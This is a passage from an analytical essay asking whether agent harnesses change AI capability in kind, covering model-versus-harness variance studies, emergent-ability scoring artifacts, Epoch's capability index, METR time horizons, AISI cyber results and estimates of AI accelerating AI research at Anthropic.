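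Running the systems without the skills, without the corrections and without either would help settle this, but Karten reports only one run of each complete system. These runs would be a particularly good test of Herd's argument. If the skills and corrections were each useless without the other, the gain would come from combining them. The 20.54% also shouldn't be compared with ARC Prize's official scores, which come from games that developers can't see.

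### Dividing the variation between model and harness

If researchers run every model in every harness, they can estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each. Wang and colleagues did this with five models, five harnesses and 107 medical tasks, and repeated everything three times. They write the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $\sigma$ as

$$\bar y_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}.$$

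Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $\alpha_m$ is how far the model's average lies from it, and $\beta_h$ is the same for the harness. The interaction $\gamma_{mh}$ is how far the pair's average lies above or below $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h$, and $\varepsilon$ is the variation between repeated runs. Squaring each term and adding up the squares gives its share of the total variation.

The model accounted for 58%, the harness for 12%, the interaction for 12% and repeated runs for 18%. The shares depended on the task. When agents had to find facts in long patient histories, the harness and interaction together accounted for 40%.

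On calculation and on searching histories, harnesses differed mainly in how often the agent submitted an answer. The rate of answering could differ by 54 points, while scores on questions that every harness answered usually differed by only two to six. Much of the harness's effect therefore came from getting the agent to submit an answer, which is valuable but doesn't make the agent better at medicine.

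Yao, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran a larger grid in *Harness-Bench*, testing ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general office, data and software tasks. They ran each combination only once. By the same calculation, applied to their published averages, the model accounts for about 51% of the variation, the harness for 11%, and interaction and chance together for 38%.

That 38% depends heavily on one model. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 52.8 across the harnesses, and scores in the harness Goose averaged 2.5 below the overall average. If those two effects simply added, Qwen would score about 50 in Goose, but it scored 25.9. Part of the problem was that Qwen kept calling a file-reading tool by a name Goose didn't recognise, while other models used Goose's command line. Without Qwen, the share due to the choice of model rises to 71%, and the share due to interaction and chance falls to 17%.

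Shares of this kind describe only the particular collection of models and harnesses tested. Adding a very weak model would raise the share attributed to models, and adding a badly made harness would raise the share attributed to harnesses, so these figures can't show that harnesses account for, say, 12% of intelligence in general. The analysis also treats each harness as a single unit, so an interaction here means that a model suits a particular harness, not that memory and planning reinforce each other.

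### Do better models need the harness less?

Better harnesses seem to help less on tasks that models already do well. Hu and colleagues found that OpenHands, a full-featured coding harness, beat a minimal one by 13.6 points on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 points with a stronger model. Yao and colleagues found that the scores of models with higher averages varied less between harnesses (a rank correlation of −0.76). Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that adding agents stopped helping once a single agent solved about 45% of tasks.

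Some of this shrinkage occurs only because stronger models have less room to improve. In *RPMS*, adding rules and memory raised the success rate by 23.9 percentage points for the small Llama model and 11.9 for the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Sonnet completed 116 of the 134 household tasks without them and 132 with them, so the addition eliminated 16 of its 18 failures, compared with 32 of Llama's 86. The addition therefore helped Sonnet more when measured by the share of the remaining gap it closed, which is how Asawa and colleagues measured the gain from memory.

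The measured effect of a harness also depends on the metric. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average score in Harness-Bench, and its scores varied little between harnesses. But the share of tasks it completed without any fault varied by nine percentage points, because a harness can affect whether the last part of a nearly finished task gets done.

On harder tasks, the choice of harness still makes a large difference, even for the strongest models. Li and colleagues ran Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. In the OpenHands harness, Claude solved 36 and GPT solved 31. In PI, a much simpler harness, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but the 24-task shift from that lead to a 19-task deficit in PI is probably too large to be.

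PI sets no time limit on commands, so a command that never finishes can leave the agent waiting until the task ends. PI therefore suits a model that sets its own limits, as GPT usually did. A model could learn this habit in training, or PI's developers could add a default limit. Either change would raise scores without improving the model's reasoning.

Hu and colleagues found a different pattern on open-ended programming, where only the stronger models could make good use of a complex harness. This is closer to what Gu expects, because it suggests that system design becomes more valuable once models pass a certain level. However, Hu and colleagues turned off the models' extended reasoning, so the harness may have helped partly by doing planning that the models could otherwise have done themselves.

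Training may therefore make an old harness less useful by moving some of its functions into the model. But a better model may also make a new harness worth building, because it can attempt longer jobs and use more complicated equipment.

### Connections that few systems have

Putting memory and planning in the same harness doesn't guarantee that they work together as Herd describes. Fan and Lan compared ten older *cognitive architectures*, computer models of how the parts of a mind cooperate, with eight general agent frameworks and 42 specialised systems. They found that modern agents already have many of the separate mechanisms, such as adaptive memory and recovery from errors, but that connections between these mechanisms were much rarer.

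For example, when the older architecture Soar can't choose its next step, it identifies the type of difficulty and opens a separate subproblem to resolve it. It then turns the solution into a rule so that it won't get stuck in the same way again. Fan and Lan reviewed modern systems and found one that matches errors to recoveries, another that can branch off and return to an earlier state, and others that learn from failure. None of them combined all of these steps the way Soar does.

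They identified six such combinations that seemed to be missing, then found that GraSP had already implemented one. GraSP estimates which skills are likely to work, combines them, checks each step, repairs failures, and makes a new plan if a repair doesn't work. None of the systems reviewed used the other five, so experiments on those systems can't have tested those combinations.

The review covers a limited set of systems, its ratings are provisional, and it doesn't count how often researchers test interactions. It also doesn't claim that copying these connections would make agents better. But it does mean that Herd's argument could still hold if a factorial experiment gave disappointing results, because switching on memory and planning together may not connect them.

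A more direct test would be to give two agents the same model, memory, planner and budget, but connect the parts in only one of them. When the connected agent got stuck on the log-in bug, it would use the type of failure to decide what to look up, and it would turn the eventual solution into a rule for later problems. The other agent would search its memory at fixed times and save its notes separately. If the connected agent did better on unfamiliar bugs, the advantage would have to come from the connection, since both agents would have the same parts.

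## Whether progress shows a break

If adding memory, tools and other agents had produced a new kind of intelligence, progress might have sped up as such systems spread. To check this, we need a measure that doesn't create jumps by itself, unlike many tests of language models.

### Sudden gains and all-or-nothing scores

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability *emergent* if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Van Duijn and colleagues explain that on some tasks, models did no better than guessing until they reached a certain size, and then improved sharply. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

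In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo traced many of the jumps to how the tasks were scored. Suppose a task has 50 steps and counts as solved only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves the task 0.5% of the time, while one at 99% solves it 61% of the time. On a test of 100 such tasks, the first model would probably score zero. If we count correct steps instead, the average rises only from 45 to 49.5 out of 50. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer and colleagues found mostly smooth curves when they replotted results with continuous measures, though they accepted that some jumps might be real.

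The rise from 0.5% to 61% still matters to anyone who needs all 50 steps done. But it isn't evidence of a new kind of ability, and neither is the similar jump from a harness that catches most errors.

### Jumps that remain

Some jumps in performance still appear when researchers use measures that can change gradually. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes tests of partly trained models on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to the right answer and the model's *Brier score*, which adds up the squared errors over all the options. With four options, a model that gives each one 25% scores 0.75, and a model that gives the right answer 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.12. Both measures improved markedly only after the model's error at predicting text had fallen below a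 certain level.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a different kind of jump, among networks that differed only in the random choices made during training. The networks fell into two groups on additions longer than those in their training data, with one group doing much better than the other. The two groups remained when the researchers used a continuous measure, the largest error on any single token of the answer.

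Averaging scores can hide jumps in ability, and a pass mark can make gradual progress look like a jump. If the share of networks that learn long addition grows steadily from 20% to 80% as networks get bigger, the average score also rises steadily, even though almost no network has half-learned it.

A jump on a continuous measure could still have an ordinary explanation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites work by Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of in-context learning, memory and knowledge of language. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears with different prompts and test questions, and whether the model has begun to use a different mechanism. All of this research concerns models on their own, and none of it tested whether adding a harness produces the same kind of jump.

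### One score from fifty benchmarks

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 benchmarks in the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Globaia, a website that charts the index, Epoch estimates each benchmark's difficulty and then fits one score to each model. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

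The best score rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards, though Epoch AI warns that the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the best score has followed a nearly straight line. Epoch AI estimates the slope at 14 points a year, compared with six for models without reasoning. The best score continued to rise by roughly 14 to 16 points a year through September 2026.

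Globaia gives one newer score, 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026. A rise of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 would give about 168. The six-point difference could be the start of a faster trend, but Epoch's uncertainty range for a single leading model can be about seven points wide.

The timing suggests that reasoning had more to do with the 2024 acceleration than harnesses did. Agents with tools, long memories and sub-agents spread mostly in 2025 and 2026, when the index was rising at a steady rate. If they had caused a break, we would expect a second acceleration in those years.

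However, a straight line doesn't prove that agents added nothing. Gains from agents may have offset a slowdown in gains from making models larger. Developers also began training models to use tools soon after training them to reason, so the two changes overlap. Epoch AI notes that its evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics, and progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

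### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to models. A model's 50% horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a three-hour horizon may finish a three-hour task much sooner than a person would.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

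| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The horizon doubled about every 6.3 months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every 3.4 months between o1 and Opus 4.6. This suggests an acceleration, but the recent rate is uncertain because METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The low end would mean a doubling every 4.8 months since o1, and the high end every 2.1 months.

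The interval is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest ones. If only five tasks were long enough to test a model's limit, a model with a 50% chance at each would solve at least four of them 19% of the time, and would then look much better than it was. For this reason, METR calls values above 16 hours unreliable on the set of tasks it used until November 2026.

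The estimated trend also depends on which tasks are included. METR originally estimated a doubling about every seven months. In January 2026, METR (2026) revised its tasks, and the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models themselves had not changed. The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

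METR added much longer tasks in its November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task that models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the rise from Opus 4.6 in February to Astra in September is about one doubling every four months. This comparison mixes two sets of tasks, but it shows no sign of a sudden break in 2026.

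Progress was much weaker on tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is easier to use when a program can check the answer, which may explain some of the difference.

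Performance on real work could also lag behind benchmark results. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that internal data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on everyday research work. At an 80% success rate, OpenAI's horizon on such work grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than expected from METR's trend. Naam had little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail about its own use.

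One of the largest departures from a forecast came from a model working without a harness. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes tests in which Astra had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Its time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Using models up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that such horizons could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The estimate for Astra is rough because it solved almost everything in the test. But if this is a real break, it is in what the model can do in a single pass, without tools, notes or other agents.

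### A sharper rise in hacking

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a clearer departure in its cyber tests, where models released in 2026 exceeded the trend set by earlier ones. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that, in one of these tests, GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

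If every step has to succeed, as in the 32-step task, raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% raises the chance of completing the task from 19% to 72%. A measure of overall success could therefore break from its trend even if the underlying skill improved only a little. AISI's results may also reflect training on programming and security, since a program can often check whether an attack has worked. Either explanation would fit a sharp rise in success at hacking while Epoch's broader index was steady.

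### Are agents speeding up their own development?

Barron and colleagues think a transition matters because of what it makes possible later. For agents, the closest equivalent would be a *research feedback loop*, in which agents help developers build better models, and those models then serve as better research assistants.

Anthropic has measured how much of this work Claude does by dividing model development into 378 kinds of task. Claude counts as *leading* a task if it does most of the work from a general request and a person then approves the result. Globaia reports that the share Claude led rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, though no task was fully automated. Anthropic had Claude make the ratings, which exactly matched staff members' ratings 59% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly 35% of the time.

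These figures describe who does the work but don't measure how fast research advances. As of September 2026, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. METR's Tom Cunningham, Nate Rush and colleagues examined Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October. In November, they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, published in the newsletter thezvi, quotes their warning that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

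The public part of Cunningham and colleagues' evidence is Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index. Scores for the company's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Cunningham and colleagues are confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. They guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, this would mean that AI alone multiplied the pace by $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7.

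Epoch's public index hadn't shown this acceleration by September, partly because METR also included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Anthropic may also have been catching up with its competitors. When Cunningham and colleagues added other companies' models, their estimate of the acceleration fell from 1.9 times to 1.4 times. The lower estimate is more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025, but too low if other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks.

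Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR's team had some disagreements about the estimate, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveats that the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster.

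Less direct evidence gives widely varying estimates. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considers this very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites an eightfold increase in the code merged each day and argues that Anthropic's researchers get more than twice as much done as before, if the new code is as good as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree.

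A large gain in individual productivity can also have a small effect on overall progress. *My picture of the present in AI*, written earlier in 2026, estimated that AI made engineering 1.6 times as fast but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only part of research, experiments also need computation, and some progress comes from more computation and data instead of better methods. If productivity rose 12-fold and overall progress rose in the same proportion, on a logarithmic scale, progress would be about 2.1 to 2.6 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate, but the proportion would probably fall as shortages of computation became more important.

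METR has also tested agents on a small piece of AI research. In the NanoGPT speedrun, volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and they had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR let six models try to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 for each run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while METR estimates that people spend about $2,500 for each 1%. The agents' improvements were real, but at the full budget they cost no less than people's. Newer models may do better.

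Even if AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic, the feedback may not continue. Let $x$ be the amount of progress, measured in years at the old pace, and $t$ the time in years from now. Suppose the pace is twice the old one today, and each further year's worth of progress multiplies it by $g$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 2g^x.$$

If $g = 1$, the doubling was a one-time jump, and the next 12 months bring two years' worth of progress. They bring 2.2 years' worth if $g = 1.1$ and 4.1 if $g = 1.5$. Globaia reports a similar contrast from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose model gives two years of progress in 2027 for a one-time jump and four to five for a loop. METR's data fit both a one-time jump and a loop.

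The jump and the loop would affect what developers can build next in very different ways. Under a strong loop, agents could soon help produce a system that is different in kind, even if today's agents aren't. For now, AI helps at Anthropic mostly by assisting researchers, and METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. One reason may be that someone still has to decide which research is worth doing, as the models' failure to design a useful test of AI systems suggests.

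### Reading a cause from a curve

Overall growth can speed up even when each part keeps growing at the same rate. Todd gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose.

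The 2024 acceleration in AI capabilities has several possible causes too, and some would be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster growth in horizons to increased spending on reinforcement learning, and predicts slower growth once that uses a large share of computation. If reinforcement learning uses 1% of a training budget, developers can increase that spending tenfold by raising the whole budget 9%. Once it uses half, a tenfold increase requires a budget 5.5 times as large. The November 2026 measurement doesn't yet show this slowdown.

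To find out whether harnesses made progress speed up, researchers could run every model since 2023 in one simple harness, and also run one older model in each year's best harness. If progress sped up just as much in the simple harness, the speed-up came from the models. If the older model also improved sharply with newer harnesses, much of the speed-up came from the harnesses. Training models for a particular harness would complicate the comparison, as it does for GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

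A smooth trend does not rule out a change in kind. Suppose larger models provide most of the gains for two years, then written reasoning, then tools, with each method adding less as the next adds more. Total progress could follow a straight line even if one of those methods let systems solve problems that the others never would have.

Epoch's index may also leave out the ability that changed. Most benchmarks start every task with an empty memory, so an agent that could learn a job over six months as well as a person does would have no chance to use that ability. It could pass the learning test without raising the index.
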